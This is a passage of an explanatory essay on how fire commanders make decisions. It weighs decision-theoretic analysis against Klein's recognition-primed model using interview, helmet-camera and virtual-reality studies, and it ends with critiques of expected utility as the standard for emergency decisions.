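The dealer then offers a guarantee that costs $60 and covers half of Joe's repairs, or all of them if they come to $100 or more. Joe would expect to gain only $24 if he bought the guarantee without knowing what kind of car he had, so it seems useless. But if he knew the car was a lemon, he could buy it with the guarantee and gain $40. The stranger's information is now worth $28, so $25 is a fair price. A new option can make information more valuable even if nobody would choose it without the information. In the burning house, a better way to attack from outside would have a similar effect. If it saved a trapped person with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, checking the floor would be worthwhile once q was above about 0.17.

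Joe's calculation also puts an upper limit of $28 on the value of any mechanic's test, because no partial test can be worth more than perfect information. He could reject a test priced above that without analysing it, but the tests he can get cost between $9 and $14, so he has to examine them. Fire commanders can use the same kind of limit. In the example, the value of perfect and instant knowledge of the floor peaks at about 0.09 lives when q is about 0.61, so any inspection whose delay is expected to lose more lives than that is a mistake.

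In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility will always look at evidence that may bear on the decision if looking uses no time or other resources. His theorem explains why so much of the advice to commanders is to gather more information, but doing so at a fire takes time, during which the fire can do more damage.

### Decision analysis

Nobody expects a commander to derive these thresholds at the door. Decision analysis, the prescriptive version of the theory, is for people who want help with a real choice and have some time. Howard and Matheson define it as a discipline for formalising the analysis of important decisions. They complain that people confuse it with decision trees, the branching diagrams analysts draw. They compare this to "confusing surgery with the scalpel", because most of the effort goes into finding the right problem and interpreting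 the results.

In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Lawrence Phillips, a practitioner with more than 50 years' experience, divides decision analysis into five steps (Phillips, 2025). The analyst first asks what has made the client uneasy, then frames the problem by choosing which objectives, options and uncertain events to include. People with the relevant knowledge supply the probabilities and values. The analyst then calculates the results and runs a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs to see whether the preferred option changes. Finally, the group agrees on what to do.

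Values are harder to obtain than the formula suggests. Analysts get them by asking a person to choose between gambles. In one of Howard's examples, a man says he would accept a certain $25 in place of an even chance of $100 or nothing. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, then $25 has a utility of 0.5. He also says a certain $40 is as good as an even chance of $25 or $100, which gives $40 a utility of 0.75. But when Howard asks the question another way, the man says he would give up the $40 only for at least a 0.8 chance of $100, which gives it a utility of 0.8 instead. Howard wrote that it would be a miracle if anyone got through a long series of such questions without contradicting themselves. The remedy is to show people their contradictions and let them think again.

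Bell and colleagues conclude that the analyst has to work with a person to build their probabilities and utilities bit by bit, rather than discover them. They add that both experts and lay people tend to be too sure of their estimates, that small probabilities are especially hard to judge, and that what people want can distort what they think is likely. All three problems would affect the commander's estimates at the burning house. The 0.02 for the sound floor is a small probability, and a commander who badly wants to reach a trapped child may persuade himself that the floor will hold.

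Sensitivity analysis makes these weaknesses tolerable. In Phillips's first published case, the board of a British manufacturer had spent 11 months refusing to change a product that had nearly killed a user. Phillips interviewed the managers and drew a 50-path decision tree that favoured a new design. At the next meeting several directors disputed the probabilities and financial figures, so he changed the numbers in front of them on a portable computer. The old product came out ahead only if he made three of the changes together, and no director believed all three. The board approved the new design at that meeting, although its members still disagreed about the inputs.

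This example favors the method, but it is only one case, and the consultant chose it. Bell and colleagues admitted in 1988 that supporters of the approach had no trial in which people randomly chosen to learn the method did better than those who had not learned it.

The case also shows how long an analysis takes. Phillips needed many interviews before he had a tree to show the board. Decision conferences, in which the people involved build the model together, are quicker, but the early one he describes took about 20 managers three days. Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management held many such conferences throughout 2005 before it recommended burying the waste deep underground. Spending that long is reasonable for a choice that will last for thousands of years. A fire commander might have time for such an analysis before a fire, when the service is buying equipment or writing procedures,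 but not during one.

### Counting the time spent thinking

Decision theory supports the objection that a method which takes three days is not rational for a burning house. Bell and colleagues note that a theorist can include time and effort among the things that affect utility. Deliberation then becomes an act like any other, and a commander should deliberate only if doing so is likely to improve the outcome by more than the delay worsens it.

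In the invented fire, the time spent calculating can cancel the benefit of choosing the better option. If q is 0.4, checking the floor scores 0.158 and entering at once scores 0.128. Suppose a commander spends a minute working out which is better and then orders the check, which takes another minute. If each minute takes 0.1 off the chance of rescue, the crew has a 0.4 chance of saving a trapped person. On a sound floor, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.02 = 0.18, and overall it is 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.128. Although he calculated correctly, this is the same score as sending the crew straight in. A commander who checks floors out of habit scores 0.158 because he doesn't spend the first minute calculating.

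So by the theory's own standard, the commander should choose without calculating at this fire. But if q were 0.1, the same habit would lead to deaths, and he would need some way to tell the two fires apart. He cannot calculate whether calculating is worthwhile, because that takes time too, so he has to rely on a judgement or rule he brought with him.

Rex Brown, who ran a decision consultancy, proposed three tests for a decision aid in *Toward a Prescriptive Science and Technology of Decision Aiding* (Brown, 1989). It should make sound use of the available information and judgement, its cost, including "delay and cognitive burden", should be acceptable, and people should be willing to use it. Logical consistency is only one part of soundness, so a method with logical flaws may still be worth using if it improves on unaided intuition.

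Brown also distinguished advice from the analysis that may support it. His example was the order "Shoot when you see the whites of their eyes!" A soldier can follow it without mathematics, but an analyst might have worked out beforehand when it is best to fire. With the invented numbers, a similar order for the burning house would be to check the floor first unless you are at least three-quarters sure that it is sound.

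## What do commanders do when researchers interview and film them?

A commander who has learned a rule such as "check the floor unless you are fairly sure it is sound" can follow it at a fire without comparing options. To find out how often commanders do compare options, and what they do the rest of the time, researchers have interviewed officers about past fires, filmed them at new ones and put them in simulated ones. Klein and his co-workers built the RPD model from the best-known of these interviews.

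### The 1985 interviews

Klein and colleagues contacted ten American fire departments, and seven agreed to take part. Some let the researchers approach any officer, while others picked the officers themselves. The 26 officers who took part had at least 12 years' experience and an average of 23, and 16 were chiefs. Each officer described a demanding incident from beginning to end without interruption. The interviewers then went back through it, drew up a timeline, and asked at each stage what the officer had known, what else he had considered and why he had acted as he did. Each interview took about two hours, and coding each incident took three to seven hours.

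The researchers collected 32 incidents in this way: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. One enormous fire at an oil pumping station counts as three of them, and two accounts describe the same fire from the viewpoints of officers of different rank. The researchers then divided the incidents into 156 "decision points", moments when the officer could have acted differently, and sorted these by how he seemed to have chosen. In most cases he had matched the situation to a prototype and done the usual thing. In some he had deliberated, or consciously compared options. In a few he had constructed a new option, as the commander on the overpass did when nothing in the standard kit would fit.

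| How the officer chose | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a prototype | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Deliberated between options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Prototype matches therefore make up 81% of the total and deliberated choices 12%. For 78% of the decisions, officers estimated that they had taken less than a minute.

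Some commanders deliberated between options. One needed to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He could use what remained of the staircase or bring in a hand ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer. Another was checking houses near a gas leak and had to decide whether to break into an empty one or look for a key. He chose not to break in because he knew some people already thought of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". A third, relieved of command by a senior officer, had to decide whether to obey an order he thought was wrong. None of them looked for further options or rated the ones they had against several aims. They usually based their choice on a single consideration, such as safety or time.

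Commanders' deliberation is much less formal than a decision analyst's weighting and scoring, but it is not always slow. Outside the pumping-station fire, five of the ten deliberated decisions took less than a minute. A commander can compare two ways into an attic in a few seconds. Klein and colleagues' argument that comparing options is probably impossible under time pressure is therefore convincing only if it means comparing many options on many aims. However, the researchers judged that somebody's life was under threat during 35 of the prototype matches but during none of those ten decisions.

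### The fire that nobody recognised

The pumping-station fire supplied only 14% of the study's decision points but almost half of its deliberated choices. The station pumped oil and natural gas from the south to the Midwest. In midwinter, with a wind chill of −40°F, one of its tanks ruptured and the oil caught fire, with flames more than 50 feet high. The site had no water, very little foam and few roads for the engines. The nearby town stood on top of the pipes, and other tanks looked ready to explode.

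Fire companies came from six small towns. At first nobody was clearly in command, and most of the firefighters wore masks against the cold, which made them hard to identify. The chiefs had never seen anything like it. They argued over every step for two days, then took the third day off to plan. "Our heads were like stone," one of them said. It took seven days to contain the fire, and Klein and colleagues attributed the success largely to consultants who had dealt with fires of this size and saw immediately what to do.

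Some emergencies are too complex for a commander to handle by recognising the type and applying the usual response, and this fire was evidently one of them. It is less certain that unfamiliarity made the chiefs deliberate, because the fire also lasted a week, which gave them time, and they decided in groups. People who have to agree must put their options into words, even if each of them would have acted on instinct alone. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that the deliberation might belong to the group and not to any individual. The consultants are better evidence that experience matters, since they faced the same fire and did not need days of argument.

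The chiefs still relied on experience for some decisions, as ten of the 22 at the station were prototype matches. The written account of the study overstates the contrast by putting the share of deliberated decisions at this fire at roughly 59%. Eight of the 22 were deliberated, which is 36%, and adding the four constructed options raises the share only to 55%.

### How much weight can the interviews bear?

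The total of 156 depends on what the researchers counted as a decision. Most officers did not feel they had chosen between options, so the interviewers asked what else they could have done. If an officer could not think of an alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might have foolishly tried, and sometimes they suggested an option themselves. They counted a decision point whenever they could find two possible actions. The percentages therefore depend partly on how good the interviewers were at finding alternatives. If they had dropped half of the prototype matches as too obvious to count, the 18 deliberated choices would have made up about 20% of the total instead of 12%.

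Interviewers can also miss decisions. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), a study of the specialists who dispatch critical-care teams, points out that researchers cannot study a decision they do not know is there, and that a newcomer will miss some. The researchers first spent time among the dispatchers without a set structure, and only then planned their structured observation. Klein's interviewers had been out on a few fire calls, but they relied mostly on what officers remembered, and an officer is unlikely to mention something he did without thinking.

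Memory is a further difficulty. Of the 32 incidents, 11 had happened less than three months before the interview, but another 11 were more than three years old. Klein and MacGregor (1988) describe the interview method in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, and point out that vivid and recent events come to mind most easily, which can affect which incidents an expert chooses to talk about. Okoli, Weller and colleagues also interviewed expert firefighters. In *Decision making strategies used by experts*, they argue that experts find it hard to put their knowledge into words and need help. But an interviewer who helps may influence the answer.

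The timings are even less precise. Officers often said that they had decided "immediately" or "automatically", and the researchers recorded this as less than a minute. They timed only the choice of an action and left out the time spent working out what was happening, which they admitted was often the most important part. So a commander who spent four minutes looking for the seat of a fire and then instantly ordered a hose to it would be recorded as deciding in under a minute.

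Coding took so long that the team did not have two people code the same incidents independently, which left no measure of how often coders would agree. Instead, a colleague read and criticised each analysis, and the two principal investigators then questioned it. Small inconsistencies remained. For example, the tables contain 18 deliberated decisions, but the discussion mentions only 16 in which an officer weighed one option against another.

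Several of the possible biases, however, would have worked against the result. The researchers expected the officers to compare options. They asked first about rules, calculation and deliberation, and turned to other explanations only when the officer could not describe any of these. When they suggested alternatives, the officers firmly insisted that they had not considered them, which is not how people try to please an interviewer. The researchers had also asked for difficult incidents, where deliberation should be more common than on an ordinary day. It would be unwise to quote 81% as a measurement, but the finding that experienced officers seldom remember comparing options looks sound.

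Later interviews were not fully independent of the RPD model, because Klein's team designed some of the questions around its parts, partly to improve it. Klein and MacGregor also acknowledged that their method varied between settings, because the time available and the sponsors' needs determined which questions they asked. Further interviews of this kind can add detail to the model, but they are not a severe test of it.

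### Cameras at real incidents

Klein and colleagues gave up riding on fire engines because serious fires were too rare to justify having observers wait for them. Nearly thirty years later, two researchers on Cohen-Hatton and colleagues' team, both fire officers, spent six consecutive 24-hour periods with crews at each of six UK fire and rescue services. They fitted each commander with a head-mounted camera at the start of the shift and followed the crew to whatever incidents occurred. Research like this was scarce. *A study identifying factors influencing decision making in dynamic emergencies* (2014) opens with the complaint that little work had been done on how people manage real incidents such as urban fires.

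The 23 commanders had held command posts for an average of nearly 14 years, and their current posts for about seven. Between them they attended 33 incidents, including house fires, car crashes, a motorway coach crash with more than 60 casualties, an animal rescue and a metal roof that had come loose from a building in a storm. Within 24 hours of each incident, the commander watched the film and explained what he or she had been thinking. Earlier work with fire officers in simulated exercises had found that people remember more when they watch footage filmed from their own viewpoint.

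The researchers coded each action commanders took on film as one of the three steps in the stage model. They coded looking round the back of a house for smoke as situation assessment, discussing whether to contain the smoke or evacuate the floors above as plan formulation, and telling a crew to start a fan and open the windows as plan execution. When the two researchers coded the same three excerpts separately, their sequences agreed more than 95% of the time. This was a small check, but a better one than the 1985 study had.

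They then used lag-sequential analysis, which measures how often one kind of activity follows another. Suppose the film shows a commander assessing three times in a row, giving two orders, planning three times, assessing once and giving another order. Removing the repetitions, as the researchers did, leaves assess, act, plan, assess, act. The commander goes from assessment to action both times, so the probability of that move is 1. For a commander who always followed the stage model, it would be 0, because assessment would always lead to planning.

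To avoid counting some commanders more than once, the researchers repeated the analysis on only the first incident each commander attended. The average probability of going from assessment to action was 0.78. After acting, commanders went back to assessment with a probability of 0.90. When they did plan, they were about as likely to assess again next as to act.

Commanders seldom began by planning, even though they had not yet committed anybody. The researchers counted from the commander's arrival and found that 19 of the 33 incidents began with assessment, 13 with an order and only one with planning. In 27 incidents, the first move from assessment was to action.

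Cohen-Hatton and colleagues compared their probabilities with 0.5, the value they would expect if a commander leaving assessment was equally likely to plan or to act. But planning was rare. An average incident contained about 41 instances of assessment, 17 of action and between five and six of planning. If whatever followed an assessment were drawn at random from those actions and plans, it would be an action about 76% of the time (17.06 out of 22.57), close to the observed 0.78. The comparison is rough, because the averages cover all 33 incidents and include repetitions. Still, it suggests that the main finding is that commanders did not plan much, and that the order of the steps adds little to it.

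Commanders may also have planned in ways the camera could not pick up. A commander who stares at a building while silently imagining a rescue looks the same on film as one who is only looking for smoke. The commanders' own explanations might have separated the two, but the researchers used them mainly to confirm codes they had already assigned. The analysis also leaves out planning in the engine on the way to a fire, although the cameras were running. Commanders had probably thought about their first order on the way, which may explain why so many incidents began with one.

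### Where the RPD model fits badly

The film supports one part of the RPD model, which is that commanders usually act without first discussing alternatives. Other parts do less well.

Expectations and mental simulation are central to the model, and both involve thinking ahead. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues looked for signs of this by grading what commanders knew just before they planned or acted. At the lowest level, a commander noticed something, such as smoke coming out of a window. At the middle level, the commander understood what it meant. At the highest, the commander anticipated what would happen, as when one said, "Even if we break those windows, it's not going to do much." Commanders reached the highest level much less often than the other two before they gave an order. Some may have anticipated silently, but they talked enough for the researchers to code noticing and understanding,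 so mental simulation should have come up more often if it were a regular part of command.

The model also gives experience a central role, so an officer who has seen hundreds of fires should recognise more of them, and move more readily from assessment to action, than one who has just been promoted. The researchers found no such relationship (the correlation was −0.04), though they noted that any correlation would be hard to detect because commanders varied so little in how often they went straight to action. Even so, the sample included eight officers with less than five years in their current post, one of whom had about a month. If new commanders go straight to action as often as experienced ones, doing so is not a sign of expertise.

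Commanders who had been in their role longer were more likely to follow a plan with action instead of going back for more information. The correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.90 in the urgent, high-risk incidents, though there were only 11 of those. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues thought the less experienced commanders might have deliberated because they were uncertain. That would be prudent if the extra information was worth the delay.

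Klein and colleagues had argued that commanders don't compare options partly because they are short of time. Yet British commanders went straight to action about as often when they had plenty of time as when they had little. They had time with the damaged roof, for example, because the area was already closed and nobody was in danger. Each group of incidents was small, with nine to 13 in each, and the researchers accepted that a wider range of emergencies might have revealed differences. If the pattern holds, though, time pressure cannot be the whole explanation.

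Habit is a simpler explanation. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues suggested that the sights and sounds of an incident might directly trigger whatever the commander has done in similar circumstances before. This would look very much like a simple match in the RPD model until the usual action stopped making sense. A commander with a goal and an expectation in mind would then notice, while one acting from habit might carry on. The captain in the hot, quiet house did notice, so his case is good support for the model. The cameras recorded too few surprises of that kind to show whether habit or matching is more common.

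### How much do commanders command?

Researchers in other countries have also found that commanders seldom plan. Rake and Njå (2009), whose work Cohen-Hatton and colleagues summarise, observed and interviewed 22 commanders about incidents in Norway and Sweden, and their impression was that the commanders were reactive and followed routines. They also interviewed 28 commanders about imaginary incidents and found more signs of deliberation. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues doubted that these interviews are a good guide to behaviour at real emergencies. But the interviews do suggest that commanders who skip planning at a fire are able to plan in other settings, so they probably skip it because of the situation or habit, not a lack of ability.

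*Unified command?* (Wolbers, 2024) reviews the Scandinavian research and adds that the commanders concentrated on immediate problems, looked only a short way ahead, and gave surprisingly few commands. *A Preliminary Examination of Command and Control by Incident Commanders* (Groenendaal and Helsloot, 2016) used helmet-camera film from 55 real incidents in the Netherlands to study how often battalion chiefs gave orders to firefighters and whether the firefighters carried them out properly. The chiefs could influence what crews did but generally did not control it.

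The decisions made at a fire do not all come from one person. Klein and colleagues also found that chiefs often left decisions to captains and lieutenants they trusted, and one chief accepted without question a report that an apartment was too dangerous to stay in. At the plastics factory described earlier, by contrast, the captain on the spongy roof did not usually work with the commander and felt that nobody believed his radio report, so he had to climb down and repeat it face to face. The study's tables list the order to leave the roof as a single commander's decision, but the captain first recognized the problem that prompted it.

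The same style of command may also suit one crew but not another. A commander who watches and rarely intervenes is probably doing the job well if the firefighters already know what to do, but has left them without a plan if they don't. Researchers can count an officer's orders on film, but they still have to judge how many were needed.

### When the options are on display

Simulations let researchers put many people through the same emergency. Keren, Franke and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing Decision Making under Stress Using Virtual Reality Environments*, placed 62 career firefighters in virtual fires, one at a time. They classed 39 as veterans and 23 as novices, with ten years' experience as the dividing line. Each firefighter stood in a ten-foot cube with projection screens for its walls, floor and ceiling.

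In one scene, the firefighter approached a closed house full of hot gas that was short of oxygen, where letting in air can cause an explosion called a backdraft. Nothing would change until he acted, but some versions contained signs that people were probably inside, so he had to weigh the danger to his crew against the chance of a rescue. In the other scene, he had little time to act because he was already inside a building with smoke thickening downwards from the ceiling, a warning that the gases might suddenly ignite in a flashover.

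The commander could press a button to call up a floating table of four possible actions. In the backdraft scene, these were attacking through the front door, or ventilating the house through a window, through the roof or from a ladder truck. He could request information about each action, such as its risks and the resources available, and hear it as a radio message. He could also choose without consulting any of it. The computer recorded what he looked up and in what order, and the researchers used these records to work out how he had decided.

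Firefighters often used the simple form of recognition when time was short, especially when a flashover looked close. They used it much less in the backdraft scene. Keren and colleagues say that firefighters are very well trained to spot the signs of a backdraft, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the difference. More likely, two goals conflicted, and recognising the danger did not settle what to do about the people who might be inside. The quiet scene also gave the firefighters time to decide.

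Keren and colleagues concluded that their results did not support Klein's finding that recognition accounts for at least 88% of decisions. That figure is too high because it excludes only the 12% of choices that officers deliberated over, and so includes cases in which they had to construct an option. Prototype matches alone account for 81%. The researchers also had a good reason to be cautious about their own results, since people who can see four options may consider ones that would never otherwise have occurred to them. The interviews may miss comparisons, because an officer could easily forget an option he considered for two seconds. The true frequency of comparison at real fires may lie between the two estimates.

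Two fire chiefs, each with more than 25 years in busy departments, were at opposite extremes in how they handled the backdraft scene. One looked up a single piece of information, recognised the danger and chose a suitable action. The other worked round the table in 17 steps, struggled to decide, and chose an action that would have caused a major explosion and almost certainly injured people. His blood pressure and heart rate showed the pattern of someone under threat, while the first chief's hardly changed.

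The researchers picked out these two men because they differed so sharply, so the comparison does not establish that recognition works better than analysis. The second chief may have searched the table because he had not recognised the situation, or because he was too stressed to use what he knew. If so, the long search was a symptom rather than the cause of his mistake. The safer conclusion is that 25 years of service guarantee neither a quick decision nor a good one. Keren and colleagues also found that veterans' blood pressure rose more than novices' in this scene, perhaps because novices did not fully grasp how dangerous it was. That explanation is plausible, but a change in blood pressure is weak evidence of what somebody understood.

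### Was the decision any good?

Most of these researchers did not try to judge whether the commanders' decisions were good. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues stated that they had not assessed decision quality. Klein and colleagues studied how officers decided, not whether they were correct, although they did come across mistakes. In one case, a commander went into the lower basement of a restaurant to find a fire and left his hose crew outside because he thought he would be quicker alone. He found it, then had to run back up several flights of stairs, collect the crew and lead them down. Klein and MacGregor accepted that the RPD model describes a way of proceeding reasonably but "does not insure optimal results".

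Calling the officers "experts" does not show that they performed well. The 1985 study selected them by rank and experience, and Klein and MacGregor warned that neither is always as closely related to performance as researchers would like. The study can therefore support the claim that officers with long service seldom compare options. To claim the same of good officers, researchers would need to know which of the 26 were good and whether they compared options less often than the others.

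The outcome of a real emergency is also a poor guide to whether the commander decided well, because nobody can run it again. One commander in the study dealt with a fire at a chemical plant where nearby storage tanks might explode. Foam is usually used to smother burning chemicals, but water cools tanks better, and using both at once dilutes the foam. So he cooled the tanks with water first, judged from the steam and heat waves when they were safe, then switched to foam. Klein and colleagues admired his skill, with reason. He later discovered that runoff had been seeping into the basement of the building next door, creating a new fire hazard. If he had used less water, he might have caused less trouble, or he might have lost the tanks. Neither his account nor a film of the fire could show which would have happened.

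Wolbers measured one part of good decision making, which is how well commanders understand the situation. In his experiment, 112 Dutch fire commanders watched five videos of a simulated fire at a storage facility and answered 15 questions after each one about what was there, what it meant and what might happen next. Some commanders worked alone, others could talk to a partner after each video, and the rest could talk to a partner throughout. Those who worked alone understood the situation best. This result is preliminary because the partners talked over a video call, nobody could walk round the fire to look for more information, and the sample was smaller than the 156 commanders Wolbers had calculated he would need to detect a medium-sized effect. The experiment also didn't test whether the commanders would have chosen well.

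Research on rescue at sea comes closer to the question. Norbert Steigenberger's 2017 book, *Decision Modes in Complex Task Environments*, drew on a three-year project on maritime search and rescue. According to the publisher's description on AbeBooks, a bookselling site, it aimed to find how different ways of deciding affect how well individuals decide. More recent maritime studies have different aims. *Judgement & Decision-Making in High-Risk Maritime Search and Rescue Operations* (2025) is a student thesis on how coordinators combine intuition, analysis and rules of thumb in simulated rescues. Lübcke (2025), in *Multimodal Collective Sensemaking in Extreme Contexts*, used video to study how rescuers make sense of a situation as a group, rather than how one person makes a choice.

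Film can also show whether commanders change after training, and Fikke, Geertsema and colleagues (2021) used it this way with Dutch officers who had learned about the common pitfalls of command. To judge the decisions themselves, researchers need an emergency whose best response they already know, and the surest way to get one is to design a simulated one, as Keren and colleagues did. Simulations are less realistic, however. Rake and Njå found more deliberation in interviews about imaginary incidents than at real ones, so commanders scored in a simulation may be deciding in a way they would not at a fire.

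## Is decision theory the wrong standard for judging emergency decisions?

Researchers need a standard for good decisions before they can score one, even in a simulation. In decision theory, the best choice is the option with the highest expected utility, which an analyst can work out. Beach and Lipshitz argued in Klein and colleagues' 1993 book that this is the wrong standard for judging most human decisions and the wrong method for helping people make them. They accepted that the theory suits some tasks and describes an ideal chooser, but objected to holding real people to that ideal.

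Applied to emergencies, the argument has four premises:

1. Experienced people seldom weigh options as the theory describes, even when they know how.
2. They do well without it.
3. The method demands more time and information than they have.
4. The theory treats a decision as a gamble, and most decisions are unlike gambles.

### Do people who ignore the theory do well?

The first premise has the most support. Beach and Lipshitz took their evidence from business, where Henry Mintzberg found that most of managers' decisions involved a single option, which they accepted or rejected. Daniel Isenberg found that managers trained in decision theory rarely used it, even when they had computer aids, and seldom followed its recommendations when these contradicted their intuition. The interviews and films of fire commanders also support the premise. Beach and Lipshitz suggested that the managers thought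 the theory was more trouble to use than it was worth. That is a good reason not to calculate, but it depends on weighing drawbacks against benefits, the kind of reasoning Beach and Lipshitz were rejecting as a general standard.

Experts can also ignore a sound rule, so their departure from a rule does not by itself show that the rule is wrong. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1969 study in which Kahneman and Tversky asked statisticians and methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how large a sample they would use in various experiments. The respondents relied on intuition and chose badly, although they knew how to calculate the right size.

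The argument therefore depends heavily on the second premise, because the theory would look like a poor guide only if people who ignore it succeed. Beach and Lipshitz described the managers as "competent, intelligent, successful executives". But a company can succeed through luck or a good product, and its executives might have done better with the theory. The evidence is thinner for fire commanders, because most of the researchers who interviewed and filmed them did not assess whether they had decided well.

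Better evidence comes from computer simulations and laboratory experiments in which simple shortcuts did about as well as decision theory, and sometimes better when time was short. This is a strong argument for using shortcuts, but some of them were scored against the theory itself. Marvin Cohen, who wrote the next two chapters of the book, explains that in one simulation the shortcuts did well in that they often picked the same option as the theory, and that another line of research used the theory's own methods as the benchmark for accuracy. Such results show that people can often meet the standard without doing the calculation, so they can hardly show that the standard is wrong.

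### The general who was certain

Beach and Lipshitz's main case is the lost Libyan airliner, described earlier, that Israeli fighters forced down in 1973. By his own account, the general, Motti Hod, had no doubt that the aircraft was hostile by the time he gave the order. He had a warning that terrorists planned to hijack an airliner, heard no radio traffic, and saw that the Egyptians had let the aircraft cross sensitive areas. After it broke off its landing, his pilots reported that all its window shades were down. A decision analyst would say that Hod was unsure whether the aircraft was lost or a terrorist weapon, and had to combine the probability of each with the value of the possible results. Beach and Lipshitz concluded that he was not making a bet and that, in the classical sense, there was hardly a decision at all.

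This is a convincing description of Hod's thinking, but the case is a weak argument for dropping decision theory as a standard. A decision theorist would have asked two questions, neither of which requires arithmetic. The first is whether Hod's certainty was justified. Hod mentioned that an Ethiopian airliner had strayed into Egyptian missile defences a few months earlier and been shot down. He took this as a reason why airline captains would keep well clear of the area, but it also showed that they sometimes got lost there. The second is what harm would have followed from letting the aircraft go, since it was flying west, away from Israel, when the fighters fired. There may have been a good answer, because a hostile aircraft could come back. In his account, though, Hod felt compelled to bring it down to find out why the pilot was so determined not to land.

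### Can a method nobody has time for still be the right standard?

The third premise is true of most fires, because no commander can list every option and estimate every probability while a building burns. What follows depends on whether expected utility is a procedure to carry out or a criterion for what makes one option better than another. Suppose the best hospital for an injured person is the one where they are most likely to recover. A paramedic might choose it by a simple rule, such as driving to the nearest trauma centre, without estimating anyone's chances. The rule is good if it usually leads to the hospital that meets the criterion.

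Some critics of decision theory still read it as a criterion for judging decisions. Cohen points out that Savage's version defines probabilities and utilities by a person's choices, so they can be worked out in any order. The person could start with how attractive an option is and find the probabilities afterwards. Fox, Cooper and Glasspool (2013), in *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making*, say that theories of this kind tend to be "agnostic about the processes or algorithms" that might put them into practice. If so, commanders' lack of time to calculate is no objection to using decision theory as the criterion.

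If decision theory only requires a person's beliefs, values and choices to be consistent, it does not determine which of them to change when they conflict. For example, a commander might think a floor will probably collapse, care about his crew and still want to send them in. He could become consistent by keeping them out or by persuading himself that the floor is sound. To say that he chose wrongly, a reviewer also needs to know which beliefs about the floor were reasonable and how much risk is acceptable. Those judgments depend on knowledge of fires and on ethics, respectively, and decision theory supplies neither.

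A defender of Beach and Lipshitz could appeal to the principle that "ought implies can": people are obliged to do only what is in their power. If a commander can't work out which action has the highest expected utility, it seems unfair to say that he ought to have taken it. One could reply that he only had to give a different order, but he didn't know which one. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe is physically able to turn the dial to the right numbers, but we wouldn't blame him for failing to open it.

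The principle protects commanders from blame for missing something they had no reliable way of finding in time, but it does not make the worse action as good as the better one. An inquiry can reasonably conclude that an officer did nothing wrong and that a different order would have given the residents a better chance. The service can learn from the second conclusion, for example by writing a rule that lets the next officer identify the better action quickly.

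### Is a fire like a gamble?

The last premise draws on Glenn Shafer's criticism of Savage, who treated uncertain decisions as gambles. Most decision makers, unlike gamblers, can keep influencing the outcome after they choose. A commander who sends a crew in can bring up a second hose or order them out again. The criticism is fair when an analyst treats the order to enter as a single bet, but a decision theorist can instead evaluate a whole strategy, including what the commander will do if the roof starts to sag. In that evaluation, being able to withdraw the crew lowers the probability that they die.

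Beach and Lipshitz also doubted that an average is meaningful for a decision that someone makes only once. They cited experiments by Gideon Keren and Willem Wagenaar in which people chose between gambles such as a 99% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $250. The second is worth more on average, $125 against $99. The gamble with the higher average was preferred by 71% of people when they would play their choice ten times, but by only about 57% when they would play it once.

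So people do see one-off choices differently, but this result conflicts with the rule of maximising average money, which decision theorists abandoned long ago. Anyone who values $250 less than 1.98 times as much as $100 can take the near-certain $100 and still maximise expected utility. Playing ten times also makes the riskier gamble much safer, because the chance of winning nothing falls from one in two to one in 1,024. The objection is even weaker for emergency services. An order to enter a particular house is given once, but a service gives similar orders at many fires, so the average outcome determines how many people survive.

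### Three views of error

If departing from decision theory is not an error in itself, researchers need another way to define error. Cohen distinguished three paradigms, which differ in what researchers do when people's decisions depart from the theory.

Until the late 1960s, most researchers took what has been called the formalist-empiricist view. If sensible people broke a rule after careful thought, the researchers tried to improve the rule. For example, many people buy insurance, although on average it costs them money. Theorists explained this behaviour as rational by measuring outcomes in utility instead of money, an idea Daniel Bernoulli had proposed in 1738.

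The rationalist view came with Kahneman and Tversky's work on heuristics and biases, the study of systematic errors in intuitive judgement. On this view, the theory is fixed and people who depart from it are mistaken. In one of their best-known problems, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that he identifies the colour correctly 80% of the time. In 100 such accidents, 15 would involve Blue cabs. The witness would correctly identify 12 of those, but he would also mistake 17 of the 85 Green cabs for Blue. The chance that the cab was Blue is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%. Most people say about 80%, and Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people ignore the proportion of Blue cabs.

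Cohen favoured a naturalistic view, in which decision theory is one tool among several and researchers should check that it fits the task before they call anyone biased. In the cab problem, people need to know how often Blue cabs cause accidents like this one, which may not match their 15% share of the city's cabs. The larger company might train its drivers better, for example. Doubt about the 15% figure does not fully explain the results, because people do use it when there is no witness. Cohen suggested that they accept it provisionally and reconsider it when other evidence contradicts it, which is reasonable when its relevance is uncertain.

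He set out six challenges to the rationalist claim that people are biased:

1. Biases may do little harm overall. One researcher looked at a group of biases known from medical diagnosis and found that they had few opportunities to occur and hardly affected treatment.
2. Real settings often let people correct a poor first judgement as new information arrives.
3. The habits that produce inconsistent answers, such as fitting evidence into a familiar pattern, are also how people use what they know.
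4. Shortcuts save effort, and the loss of accuracy may be worth it.
5. People may be reasoning correctly about a different version of the problem from the one the experimenter had in mind.
6. There may be sound standards of reasoning other than the usual decision theory.

These challenges do not apply equally well to emergencies. The second suits a commander who can move a hose from the wrong window after seeing no change in the smoke, but not one who has sent a crew onto a floor that is about to collapse. Cohen cites the view that very few decisions, such as having a child or waging nuclear war, require irreversible commitment, but a fire commander may face one in an ordinary week. The third and fourth fit commanders well, since they know a lot and have little time. The fifth is easy to overuse. Cohen admitted that someone free to choose the structure and the numbers could find a version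 of the theory to fit virtually any behaviour, so finding one does not prove that a person was rational.

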